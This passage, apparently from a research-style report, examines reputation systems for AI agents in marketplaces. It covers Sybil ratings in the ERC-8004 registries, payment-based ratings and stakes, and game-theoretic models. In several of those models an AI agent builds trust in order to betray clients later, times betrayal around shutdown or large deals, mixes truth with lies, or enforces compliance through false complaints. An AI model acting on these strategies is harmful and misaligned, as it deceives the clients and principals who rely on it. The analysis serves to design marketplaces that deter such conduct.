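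This works only if the copies behave alike, but operators can give the same model very different instructions. Suppose 100 operators each run one copy of a model that is honest by default, and one of them tells its copy to manipulate every client. The model's complaint rate rises only from 5% to 5.1%. By the same measure of prediction error, clients could need more than 400,000 dealings to tell those rates apart. The manipulative operator keeps its profit, while the complaints count against all 100 operators.

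If the manipulation does come to light, a shared record also hurts operators who had no part in it. Suppose clients stop trusting a model as soon as anyone catches one of its copies manipulating, and each of the 99 other operators has a 1% chance of causing this in a given year. An honest operator then has a 63% chance of losing its clients' trust because of what another operator did. It also has less reason to stay honest, because it will probably lose that trust anyway. The developer earns money from all the copies and would bear much of the loss, so a shared record gives it a strong reason to prevent manipulation, but gives each operator a weak one. Clients would also need a separate record for each operator to know whose instructions were at fault.

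### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

The ERC-8004 registries are an example of a system where names cost little to register and anyone can write to the record. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch in early 2026 through May 13.

An operator registers an agent by creating an identity token, which can point to a file describing the agent and its services. Any account can then rate the agent, except its owner or an account the owner authorized to operate it. A rating is a number with optional tags that name what it measures. Reviewers may attach proof that they paid the agent, but the registry neither requires nor checks it. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but the registry for these was not yet running.

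Most of the 173,473 registered identities did not represent working agents. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. The share of working agents may be even lower, because an operator can list a service that does not work.

On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Submitting a rating cost a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Even if scores were limited to between 0 and 100, one extra perfect rating would lift the median agent's average to 90.

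The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings. Clients are supposed to choose which reviewers to count, but systems for judging which reviewers to trust do not exist yet.

The study also looked for Sybil identities, multiple identities run by one party, often to praise or rate itself. A new blockchain account needs funds before it can pay transaction fees, so the researchers traced where each reviewer's first funds came from and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source.

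| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Accounts with a common source of funds may have different owners. Two strangers who bought their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange could both have received it from that exchange's wallet. A platform might also fund its users' accounts so that they can start trading. The method excludes smart contracts as funders, but an exchange's wallet is often an ordinary account. The flagged shares could therefore be too high.

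The method can also miss Sybil identities. It will miss accounts that are each funded from a different source, and it may miss accounts funded through a smart contract. The researchers found one operator on Base that used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction, so the ratings were probably manipulation.

It is less clear whether most of the flagged ratings were attempts at self-praise. Among affected agents that also have other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowers a typical agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if operators were inflating their own scores. But it raises the typical score by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and makes almost no difference on Base. One group of 20 reviewers wrote about three quarters of all the ratings on BNB Smart Chain, and most of its scores were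 70. The group could be an automated service scoring agents in bulk. Whatever its purpose, a client who took its members for independent customers would still be misled.

### Ratings based on payments

One way to make fake praise expensive is to judge providers by whom buyers pay rather than by what reviewers write. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a provider by following payments outward, starting with the client's own. Suppose your agent regularly buys from a data service, and some of that service's other buyers also pay a translator your agent has never tried. Those buyers count in the translator's favor, and they count for more if they have spent more with both.

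An attacker can create thousands of fake buyers and keep the money they spend by having them pay its own provider. But those payments count toward its rating only if the fake buyers also pay providers that your agent already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker's rating cannot exceed what it spends on those providers, no matter how many identities it creates.

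*Anduin* tested the idea on a record of 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total, by trying to predict which new provider each of 813 buyers would pay next. The best of its three methods ranked the right provider first for about 23% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. A standard recommendation method, which counts how many buyers who share a provider with the given buyer have paid each candidate, did equally well. But an attacker could reach the top of all 813 lists for $358 under the standard method, compared with $8,259 under *Anduin*.

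That is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent, but individual buyers can be much cheaper to target. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291.

More basically, the test measured whether *Anduin* can predict purchases, not whether it can identify honest providers. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers a buyer already uses, and that any payment from an honest buyer reflects genuine service. But a manipulated client who is happy with the advice also pays, which improves the adviser's rating. New providers face another form of dues, because they have no rating until someone risks buying from them.

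The researchers did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that agents used for most of these payments. Circle has a commercial interest in payment records becoming the basis for trust between agents.

### Payment caps and verified principals

A marketplace could also limit how much clients can lose to a provider. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a system in which each agent extends a limited amount of trust to certain others. A payment goes through only if there is enough unused trust along the paths from the payer to the recipient. If honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to a dishonest operator's accounts, they can never have more than $20 at risk with that operator at once, however many accounts it runs. Each payment ties up some of the trust until the client reports on the service. A good or neutral report frees that trust for later payments,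 and a bad one cancels it permanently.

The system has to start from a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest. Authorizing a common payment also costs between $0.04 and $0.21, while the median payment in the *Anduin* data was one cent. The cap also depends on clients' reports, which is the greater problem for deterring manipulation. If clients do not realize that an adviser has manipulated them, their good reports free the trust, and the adviser can use the same $20 repeatedly.

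Tying each identity to a verified principal would deal with whitewashing more directly. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links the user responsible for an agent, the code it runs, and an accountable identity on a blockchain. An operator that replaced the code or opened a new account would still be answerable for what the agent had done. So far, the researchers have measured the overhead of verification in a prototype and simulated attacks on the accompanying reputation system. Verification also shows only who is responsible, and a principal could still avoid a bad record by setting up a new company or paying someone else to register.

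Some honest people have good reasons not to reveal who they are, such as members of a support group for people with AIDS. Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to hold such people accountable without identifying them. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies only one pseudonym for them in each marketplace. It uses a blind signature, which works like signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The signature comes through onto the letter, but the intermediary never sees the pseudonym. People who ruin their reputation cannot get a second certified pseudonym, so others can trust a newcomer who has one. In Friedman and Resnick's model, this restores full cooperation apart from mistakes, and newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they establish a reputation.

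A rule of one pseudonym per person is harder to apply to a company that runs thousands of agents for different purposes. If the agents all share a pseudonym, one badly instructed agent can ruin the reputation of the rest. If the intermediary certifies a pseudonym for each agent, the company can abandon the pseudonyms with bad records.

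## When betraying a good reputation pays

Even an agent that could never change its name might gain by betraying clients whose trust it had earned through honest conduct. In the product-choice game, manipulating a trusting client brings the same extra payoff of 1 however good the agent's reputation is. In real markets, clients entrust more to a well-regarded agent, so a good reputation also raises the gain from betrayal. Some agents may build a reputation because they expect this gain to eventually exceed the loss of future business.

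### Advisers who build trust in order to use it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an adviser whose motives the client does not know. The adviser can show that it is reliable only through its conduct, so it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. In the summary of Sobel's model in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022), the adviser is either a friend who always tells the truth or an enemy whose interests conflict sharply with the client's. An enemy first builds a reputation as a friend, then times its deceit to gain as much as possible.

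Suppose a client will ask for advice on two investments, the first with $1,000 at stake and the second with $10,000. The client thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend rather than an enemy, which gains whatever the client loses. If an enemy lies about the first investment, it gains $1,000, but the client won't listen to it about the second. If it tells the truth about the first, it can lie about the second and gain $10,000.

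A friend and an enemy will therefore both tell the truth about the first investment, so the client can't tell from its good experience which one it has. The client still thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend, follows its advice on the second investment, and has a 40% chance of losing $10,000. If the larger investment had come first, an enemy would have lied about it immediately. A long record of honest advice on small matters is weak evidence of how an adviser will behave when the stakes are high.

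In this example, one lie exposes the enemy permanently. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose information is sometimes wrong, such as company insiders who can announce false news and trade on the resulting prices. Honest insiders make mistakes too, so investors cannot be sure that a false tip was a lie. An opportunistic insider can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without investors ever fully finding out.

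Suppose an honest insider's tips are right 80% of the time. An opportunist who lies gives the opposite of the honest tip, which is right 20% of the time. Investors are 90% sure the insider is honest, and expect an opportunist to lie every time. One wrong tip lowers their confidence to 69%, and one correct tip afterwards restores it to 90%. If honest insiders never made mistakes, one wrong tip would reduce that confidence to zero.

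An opportunist can take advantage of this by mixing truth and lies. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes the bad advisers in both models as sometimes telling the truth to build their reputations and sometimes lying to exploit them. Investors who expected this would learn even less from each tip. By the reasoning of Cripps and colleagues, the investors should still eventually become convinced that the insider is an opportunist, but by then it may have misled them many times.

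AI agents can use the same excuse. Mittal (2026) argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that the characteristic failure in networks of AI agents is the "confident-wrong" answer, a fluent, well-formed but incorrect answer that shows no sign of doubt. These answers are honest mistakes, but a client who is used to them could easily assume that a deliberate falsehood is another one.

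The temptation to mislead also depends on how often an adviser has something true to offer. In *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders*, Gelsomini studies traders who sometimes have inside information and whose trades become public. None of them is honest by nature. A trader who cares little about future profits would always mislead the market, so the market ignores what it discloses. A trader who cares enough about the future discloses honestly when informed, but when uninformed it may bluff by buying shares, disclosing the purchase and selling after the price rises. A bluff can move the price the wrong way and damage the credibility the trader could use when it is next informed. Traders who are informed more often therefore bluff less, and those informed often enough never do. An AI adviser with expertise would similarly have more to lose by making things up than one that rarely knows anything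 useful.

### Spending trust and earning it back

Sobel's friend never lies, no matter how much there is to gain from lying. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) drops this assumption and studies a seller who always has something to gain by cheating. Clients know this, but they don't know how much the seller would gain.

In each period, a new client decides whether to trust the seller. If the client does not, both get 0. A trusted seller gets 1 if it cheats and 1 minus *θ* if it is honest, where *θ* is the cost of honesty. This cost is between 0 and 1, never changes, and is known only to the seller. Clients see how all earlier dealings turned out, and trust the seller only if they think the chance that it will be honest is at least *γ*.

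Pei proved that a patient seller's payoff in its best equilibrium is

(1 − *γθ*) × (1 − *θ*₁)/(1 − *γθ*₁),

where *θ*₁ is the lowest cost that clients think possible. The first factor is what the seller would earn if it could commit to being honest just often enough for clients to trust it. The second is below 1 and reflects the fact that even the least tempted seller cannot make such a commitment.

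Suppose clients require at least a 50% chance of honesty and think the seller's cost may be 0.2 or 0.6. A seller with a cost of 0.6 can then earn up to 0.7 × 0.8/0.9, or about 0.62, compared with at most 0.4 if clients knew its cost. A seller with a cost of 0.2 can earn at most 0.8 whether or not clients know its cost. Only the higher-cost seller, which is more tempted to cheat, benefits from the clients' uncertainty, and it does so by cheating clients who hope its cost is low.

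Pei's equilibria begin with a long phase in which clients trust the seller and slowly learn about its cost. The least tempted type chooses at random between honesty and cheating. More tempted types also randomize, but are honest less often. When clients are almost sure that they face the least tempted type, a more tempted one cheats for certain. This damages its reputation, but it can repair the damage with more honest dealings, because its reputation depends only on how many times it has been honest and how many times it has cheated. Eventually clients stop learning, and no type gains from their uncertainty any longer. This first phase lasts longer if the seller is more patient or clients need less persuading.

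In all the equilibria that are best for the seller, a patient seller whose cost is neither the highest nor the lowest ends up being honest about as often as clients require, which is half the time in this example. The game also has equilibria in which clients never trust the seller.

Mathevet and colleagues found a similar pattern for a sender of public messages, such as a health agency that warns people about an infectious disease. People want to take precautions only when the risk is high, but the agency wants them to do so every day. Its reputation is the probability that it is the kind of agency that lies at a fixed, modest rate. In the equilibrium that is best for a strategic agency, it generally lies more often as its reputation improves. When its reputation is very high, it issues a warning on every safe day, and people still believe it. Mathevet and colleagues call this "cashing in".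 They cite Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal evidence that firms relax their standards at the height of their popularity, though neither example shows that a firm built its reputation to exploit it.

As the agency becomes more patient, it lies on every safe day only when its reputation is close to perfect, but it still lies on some safe days when its reputation is lower. Suppose 30% of days are dangerous, and people take precautions if warnings are right at least half the time. A very patient agency then warns people on every dangerous day and on about 43% of safe days, so exactly half of its warnings are right. Patience makes outright betrayal less likely in this case, but the agency still deceives people as often as it can without losing their trust.

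### The value of a reputation and the gain from betraying it

*Tempting the Agent* compares the two values directly. Gatta and colleagues divide an agent's reputation into a level, which is its average score, and a maturity, which is the amount of evidence behind that score. Together these determine the agent's volume, the value of the business that clients entrust to it in each period. In the paper's simulations, volume is the square root of the product of level and maturity, both measured from 0 to 1. An agent with a perfect score therefore has a volume of 1 if it has a full record, but only 0.1 if it has 1% of a full record.

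In each period, the agent either serves its clients honestly or betrays them. An honest agent earns a fee on its volume and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later scores. An agent that betrays its clients takes a larger share of the volume than the fee, for example by keeping their deposits. It then pays a re-entry cost and starts again as a newcomer. A marketplace may also require a stake, a deposit proportional to volume that the agent forfeits if it betrays anyone.

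The temptation to betray is the value of betrayal minus the value of honesty:

(*θ* − *f* − *s*)*v* − *k* + *c* + δ*V*(new) − [δ*V*(kept) − *q*].

Here *v* is the volume, and *θ* is now the share of it that the agent can take. The fee and the stake are shares *f* and *s* of the volume. The first term is the immediate gain from betrayal, after subtracting the lost fee and the forfeited stake. The re-entry cost is *k*. An honest agent bears a cost *c* because its stake ties up money, which makes betrayal more attractive. *V*(new) and *V*(kept) are the values of the agent's future business after betrayal and after honesty, and *q* is what an honest agent spends on quality. The agent betrays its clients if the total is positive.

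Suppose an agent has a volume of 100, charges a 5% fee, and could take 60% of the volume. A new identity would have a volume of 10, and re-entry costs 6. There is no stake, quality costs nothing, and volume stays constant while the agent is honest. The table compares betraying clients now with staying honest forever.

| | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95, free re-entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain, minus the lost fee | 55 | 55 | 55 |
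| Re-entry cost | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Future business under new identities | 9.5 | 4.5 | 114 |
| Future business under the old identity | −95 | −45 | −95 |
| Temptation to betray | −36.5 | 8.5 | 74 |

At δ = 0.95, a fee of 5 per period is worth 100. Betrayal brings in 60 immediately, and the agent then pays 6 to start an honest business worth 9.5, for a total of 63.5, so it stays honest. At δ = 0.9, the fees are worth only 50 and betrayal is worth 58.5, so the agent betrays. It cares less about future fees but can still take 60 immediately.

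If re-entry is free, the agent can take 6 from the clients of each new identity, more than the 5 per period it earned honestly under the old one. At δ = 0.95, betraying clients in every period is worth 174. Honesty is worthwhile only if re-entry costs at least 3.7, less than one period's fees.

This calculation assumes that clients always give newcomers a volume of 10, even when newcomers keep betraying them. Clients would probably become more cautious. With free re-entry at δ = 0.95, they could make honesty worthwhile by giving newcomers a volume of no more than about 3.5. Honest newcomers would then lose business because whitewashing is easy, as they do in Friedman and Resnick's model.

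### When a better reputation increases the temptation

In the example, each additional unit of volume lets the agent either take 0.6 once or earn a fee of 0.05 every period. At δ = 0.95, the fees are worth 1, which is more than 0.6, so growth makes honesty more attractive. At δ = 0.9, they are worth only 0.5, so growth makes betrayal more attractive. In the model, an agent with δ = 0.9 and constant volume is honest if its volume is below 15, because the re-entry cost exceeds the extra gain from betrayal, and betrays its clients if its volume is above 15.

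Gatta and colleagues prove the general condition for reputations that change very slowly. With no stake, temptation rises with reputation when *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − δ), meaning that the agent can take more from each unit of volume than it could ever earn in fees on that unit. In their simulations with faster-changing reputations, temptation can rise over one part of the reputation range and fall over another.

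An agent that expects to grow may also postpone a betrayal to gain more from it. At δ = 0.9 and a volume of 100, growth of about 2% per period is enough to make waiting worthwhile. The agent would then behave like Sobel's enemy, staying honest as long as its business grew fast enough. It would betray its clients when growth slowed, and a client who saw only the growing record would have no warning.

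### Keeping a damaged identity or starting again

Gatta and colleagues also found that an agent is usually more tempted to betray its clients if it can keep its damaged identity than if it has to start again with a new one. This seems to conflict with the finding that reputation deters less when agents can easily start again.

One betrayal may do little damage to a long record. In some of the simulations, each period's feedback makes up a tenth of the agent's score. A single betrayal then lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.9 and reduces volume by only about 5%. If the agent in the example could keep 95% of its volume, betrayal would be worth at least 150 at δ = 0.95, compared with 63.5 if it had to restart.

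Forcing an agent to restart deters betrayal because it destroys a valuable record, but letting agents restart easily weakens deterrence because they can escape a record that has become worthless. An agent that can choose will keep its old identity if it still attracts enough business, and otherwise open a new one. A marketplace has to make both options unattractive, for example by reducing a proven betrayer's volume of business to that of a newcomer and making new identities costly or slow to grow.

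### Last dealings and exceptional deals

In its final period, the agent in the example earns 5 from honesty and 60 from betrayal, whatever its discount factor is. If everyone knows when that period is and knows that the agent cares only about its own payoff, nobody will trust it then. It therefore has no reputation to protect in the period before, so nobody will trust it in that period either, and so on back to the first. Gelsomini notes that the same happens with a trader who is certain to have no inside information after some date.

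Trust can survive until the last period if clients think the adviser might share their interests. In Morris's model, a good adviser tells the truth in that period, and a biased one recommends its favorite option regardless of the facts. Suppose the client initially gives that option a 50% chance of being right, is 90% sure that the adviser is good, and knows that the adviser's information is right 90% of the time. If the adviser recommends the option, the client thinks there is an 83% chance that it is right. If the adviser is biased, the true chance is still 50%. A biased adviser with a better reputation gains more from this last recommendation, so it has a reason to protect its reputation until then.

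The agent or its principal may know the shutdown date when clients do not. In the example, an agent with a δ of 0.95 that privately learned the date would do best to stay honest until its last period and then take the 60. Uncertainty about the date can make the agent betray its clients sooner. Suppose an otherwise perfectly patient agent faces the same chance of shutdown after every period. If that chance is more than one in twelve, the agent does best to betray its clients immediately, because it can expect to collect fewer than twelve more fees of 5, worth less than the 60 from betrayal.

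A re-entry cost does not deter an agent that intends to leave, because the agent never pays it. Even the agent with a δ of 0.9 in the table would do better to take 60 and leave than to pay 6 to return to a business worth 4.5, so no re-entry cost would keep it honest.

If a principal decides how its agent behaves, replacing the agent does not necessarily create a final period. The principal will still want business for the next agent, which gives it a reason to protect its reputation if clients hold it responsible for what the last agent did.

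One exceptionally large deal can also make betrayal worthwhile. Suppose the agent in the example normally has a volume of 100, and a client offers it a larger deal. It can earn a 5% fee honestly and keep its usual business, or betray the client, take 60%, and start again with a volume of 10.

| Discount factor | Largest deal for which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 166 |
| 0.98 | 412 |
| 0.99 | 821 |

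At δ = 0.95, a deal two thirds larger than usual is enough to make the agent betray its client. In the table, later deals return to normal size. If the agent expected more large deals, its reputation would be worth more, so only a larger deal would tempt it.

### Stakes, escrow and limits on exposure

A stake gives the agent something to lose besides future business. Suppose the agent with a δ of 0.9 has to deposit 20, and tying up the deposit costs it 1% of that amount per period. Taking 60 and leaving is then worth 40, because the agent loses its stake, while honesty is worth 48. A stake of about 11 would be enough to keep the agent honest. If tying up the money cost 4% per period, the stake would have to be about 17, because the agent would earn less from honesty.

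Over a long period, keeping a stake can cost more than losing it. An agent with a discount factor δ of 0.98 that pays 3% per period to tie up its money bears a total discounted cost of 1.5 times the stake. Gatta and colleagues show that a larger stake can then make betrayal relatively more attractive to an agent with a large volume. But in their model where reputations change very slowly, raising the stake never turns an honest agent into a dishonest one, as long as tying up a unit of money costs less than the fee on a unit of volume. Larger stakes can also reduce the quality of honest agents' work, because they earn less from the extra business that a better score would bring.

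A marketplace could hold the stake until it has checked the agent's last dealings, so that the agent still has something to lose in its final period. With no future income at risk by then, the agent in the example would need a stake of at least 55 to deter it from betrayal.

Escrow reduces how much an agent can take. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed for Ethereum in February 2026, a client pays for a task in advance, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client. In the example with a δ of 0.9, escrow would make honesty worthwhile if it reduced the share the agent could take from 60% to below 50%. But escrow protects only the money it holds. An AI investment adviser could deliver a report and collect the escrowed fee, even if the report steered the client's savings into a bad fund that paid the adviser's operator a commission.

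A marketplace could also limit the total size of an agent's open deals. A limit of 150 would keep the agent with a δ of 0.95 honest. If the limit applied to each deal separately, the agent could accept two deals of 100 and betray both clients.

Someone also has to decide when an agent forfeits its stake. Mittal proposes that agents stake money on claims about their abilities and lose it if a client confirms that a confident answer was wrong. Independent testers would vouch for agents and forfeit a bond if a repeat test showed they had exaggerated the results. Honesty is more profitable in this scheme once keeping up a false claim costs more than it earns. Mittal acknowledges that some abilities are expensive to retest, and that an agent and a tester can profit from colluding until clients have seen enough bad results.

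Manipulation is harder to prove than theft. In the example so far, everyone finds out about a betrayal immediately, as they would if the agent disappeared with their deposits. Suppose instead that the agent with a δ of 0.95 takes the same 60 through covert manipulation and loses its reputation only if clients notice. Honesty is then worthwhile only if they notice at least 60% of the time. If they notice 15% of the time, deterring the agent takes a stake of about 275, nearly three times its volume, even ignoring the cost of tying up that much money. The marketplace also could not seize the stake whenever a client complained, because an honest agent that drew a complaint in 5% of periods would lose about 14 per period on average, nearly three times what it earns in fees.

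## Two long-lived agents, and reputations for the wrong conduct

Most of the clients so far have dealt with the agent once and then left. But a buyer's purchasing agent might negotiate with the same supplier's agent every week for years. The Fudenberg–Levine guarantee is weaker in this case, even though honesty might seem easier to establish when each side can remember what the other did and respond to it. A partner that also cares about the future may have reasons not to trust an agent, even when it fully expects that agent to be honest.

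### A partner that is afraid to trust

Mailath and Samuelson demonstrate the problem with an example adapted from work by Schmidt. In the version used here, two AI agents run a project together. One of them, "the agent", either shares its information honestly or withholds it. Its partner can trust the information, work alone, or carry out an audit that greatly lowers the agent's payoff. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first, then the partner's.

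| | Partner trusts | Partner works alone | Partner audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent shares | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| Agent withholds | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Both sides do best when the agent shares and the partner trusts. If each partner stayed for only one period and saw some chance that the agent was a type that always shares, a patient agent would be assured of nearly 10 per period.

Now suppose the partner stays for the whole game, and the two have settled into a pattern in which the partner trusts in one period and audits in the next. The partner thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is strategic and a 10% chance that it always shares. It gives the remaining 10% to a punishing type, which shares as long as the partner keeps to the pattern and withholds forever once the partner breaks it. A strategic agent shares in every period, and if it is patient, its payoff averages about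 1.5.

The partner could get 10 instead of 9 by trusting the agent in a period when the pattern called for an audit. But if the agent is the punishing type, the partner would then get at most 1 in every later period. A 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of 1 is worth 9.1, less than the 9.5 the partner averages by keeping to the pattern. The partner therefore never breaks the pattern, and never finds out how the agent would have reacted. Only a partner with a discount factor below about 0.65 would break it.

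The agent can't end the audits by continuing to share, because all three types share and the partner learns nothing from it. If the agent withholds in protest, the partner works alone from then on, and the agent gets 1 per period. The partner is certain that the agent will share, but not that it would keep sharing whatever the partner did. This uncertainty doesn't matter to a client who deals with the agent only once.

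The problem can arise without a strange punishing type. Mailath and Samuelson mention a similar example in which the partner fears only what a strategic agent would do next. Honesty is still possible between lasting partners, since in other equilibria they trust each other and both do well. But the agent is no longer guaranteed to avoid the bad equilibria.

### Where a guarantee survives

Schmidt found in 1993 that this fear cannot interfere in games of conflicting interests, where the agent's best commitment already holds the partner to its minmax payoff. This is the lowest payoff the agent can force on a partner that responds as well as it can. Since no punishment could be worse, the partner responds in its short-run interest. If the partner gives the commitment type any positive probability, and the agent is sufficiently more patient than the partner, the agent earns nearly its Stackelberg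 payoff in every equilibrium.

The chain store's price war meets this condition, but honesty in the product-choice game does not. A manipulative agent could hold its partner to a payoff of 1, while an honest one gives a trusting partner 3. Because the partner can get more than 1 from an honest agent, the theorem guarantees nothing to an agent that wants a reputation for honesty.

Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas (1996), in *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, proved a weaker bound for games in general. A partner will not indefinitely respond in ways that give it less than its minmax payoff. The agent is therefore guaranteed at least the lowest payoff its committed action brings against responses that give the partner its minmax payoff or more. In the product-choice game, a partner that distrusts an honest agent still gets 2, which is above its minmax payoff of 1. The bound has to allow for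 that response, so it guarantees the agent only 0, although the agent could get 1 by manipulating in every period. Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas also found that the bound does not improve when commitment types can follow more complicated rules, as long as the rules are finitely complicated.

These results require the agent to be much more patient than its partner. Mailath and Samuelson explain that a guarantee needs some asymmetry, because both sides usually can't get their Stackelberg payoffs at once. Atakan and Ekmekci (2014), in *Reputation in Repeated Moral Hazard Games*, add that an equally patient partner may accept short-term losses to test whether the agent will carry out its threats or promises. Cripps and Thomas showed in 1997 that such testing can make a reputation not worth building when both sides see each other's conduct exactly. Two later papers proved guarantees for narrower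 sets of games, but neither covers honesty in the product-choice game. Chan (2000) covers certain games in which the committed action is also the agent's best choice in a single dealing, whatever the partner does, and Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005) cover games with a strict form of conflicting interests.

Atakan and Ekmekci found that noise can help when the agent sees only a noisy signal of what its partner did and any signal can follow any action. Even a partner that always keeps to the pattern will then sometimes appear to have broken it, and will learn from the agent's response about punishments it would never have dared to provoke. In the project example, such noise would guarantee a patient agent nearly 10, even against an equally patient partner.

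The theorem requires that the partner see the agent's conduct exactly and that only the agent's type be in doubt. The partner must also think the agent might be a commitment type that can secure the highest payoff the agent could get while leaving the partner at least its minmax payoff. Unless one fixed action is enough to secure that payoff, the outcome must leave the partner with strictly more than its minmax payoff. The product-choice game fails this last condition. The agent's highest such payoff is 2⅔, which it gets if its partner always trusts it and it is honest a third of the time, but this leaves the partner with exactly its minmax payoff of 1.

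### Two AI agents on equal terms

Two similar AI agents that deal directly with each other would meet few of these conditions. Neither would be much more patient than the other, and each would be unsure of the other's type. Atakan and Ekmekci acknowledge that their result does not hold when there is doubt on both sides. Their result also requires the agent's conduct to be clear and the partner's to be noisy. Manipulation would probably reverse this, because a log would record that the partner accepted an offer but might not show that the agent had misled it. Whether the guarantee holds when the agent's own conduct is noisy is an open question.

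Two long-lived agents would have to rely on the punishment mechanism, which is just as consistent with an equilibrium in which neither ever trusts the other.

An agent with many regular clients is in a better position. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values*, notes that a very large population of long-lived clients can behave like a series of short-lived ones if the seller and future clients see only how clients behave overall. No single client's choice then affects what happens later. An AI seller that kept records on each client could undo this, because clients would again have to consider how it might respond to them individually.

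### A reputation for punishing refusal

Schmidt's condition fits threats much better than it fits honesty. Suppose an agent regularly demands a concession from its partner. If the partner concedes, the agent gets 5 and the partner gets 0. If the partner refuses and the agent does nothing, both get 2. If the agent punishes the refusal, perhaps with a false complaint to the marketplace, both get −1. These payoffs come from Mailath and Samuelson's version of the chain-store game.

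In a single dealing, the agent would do better not to punish a refusal. But if the partner thinks the agent might be a type that punishes every refusal, a sufficiently patient agent can count on earning nearly 5 per period, the highest payoff in the game. This follows from the same theorem that guarantees an honest seller nothing.

More elaborate threats can give the agent an even higher payoff. Mailath and Samuelson describe a commitment type, due to Evans and Thomas (1997), that demands a particular response from its partner and punishes each refusal for longer than the last. If both sides are patient, and the agent much more so, the possibility of such a type can guarantee the agent nearly the highest payoff that leaves the partner its minmax payoff. In the product-choice game, that highest payoff is 2⅔. Such a reputation would protect manipulation instead of deterring it, because the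 agent would insist on trust in every period while manipulating its partner in about two periods out of three. The partner would get barely more than it could by always distrusting a manipulator.

Partners probably would not suspect exactly this type. Mailath and Samuelson point out that complicated commitment types are harder to regard as natural. No machine with a finite number of internal states could follow this rule, because the rule requires keeping count of punishments that grow without limit. A type that punishes every refusal is much easier to believe, since an operator could create one with a single line of instructions. The partner's best protection is being able to leave, provided the agent cannot harm it afterwards.

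### The mechanic nobody hires

Reputation can reward the wrong conduct even when the agent and its clients want the same thing. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models an expert, such as a car mechanic, whose concern to look good destroys all the value of its services.

Each customer's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one is worth −2. A customer will then hire the mechanic only if the repair has at least a two-thirds chance of being right. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the customer. But customers think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is a bad one, who always replaces the engine. They can see which repairs earlier customers got, but not whether the cars needed them.

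If a good mechanic always did the right repair, it would replace the engine in half the cars. Each replacement would therefore double the odds that the mechanic was bad, while a single tune-up would prove that it was good. After seven replacements in a row, customers would put the chance of a bad mechanic at 56%. After eight, they would put it at 72%, and nobody would hire the mechanic again.

Suppose the mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and the eighth car really needs a new one. If the mechanic replaces the engine, it earns 1 and gets no more customers. If it does a useless tune-up instead, it loses 2 but proves that it is good, and then earns 1 from every later customer. It does the tune-up if its discount factor is above 0.75.

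The eighth customer can foresee this. A good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, and a bad one will replace the engine whatever the car needs. Either will be wrong half the time, so the customer stays away. Seven replacements are now enough to end the business, which gives a good mechanic the same reason to do a tune-up on the seventh car even if it needs a new engine. The seventh customer therefore stays away too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier customer. Nobody ever hires the mechanic, although customers are 99% sure that the mechanic is good. If good mechanics could have done the right repairs, only one in 256 would have begun with eight replacements in a row.

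This argument assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, explains that without this assumption the mechanic may sometimes find work, but the payoffs of good mechanics and their customers still approach zero as the mechanic becomes more patient. Patience makes a reputation more valuable in the Fudenberg–Levine theorem, but here it also makes the mechanic more willing to sacrifice a customer's interests to protect that reputation.

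### When caring about reputation does harm

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identified the conditions that produce this result in a broader class of games:

- Clients can refuse to deal with the agent, and later clients then learn nothing about how it would have behaved.
- Any conduct that is good enough to attract clients sometimes produces evidence that would be more likely from a bad agent.
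- The agent can make that evidence less likely by doing something that does not attract clients.
- Clients cannot do anything worse to the agent than leave.
- Clients think it sufficiently unlikely that the agent is a type that does the right thing however it looks.

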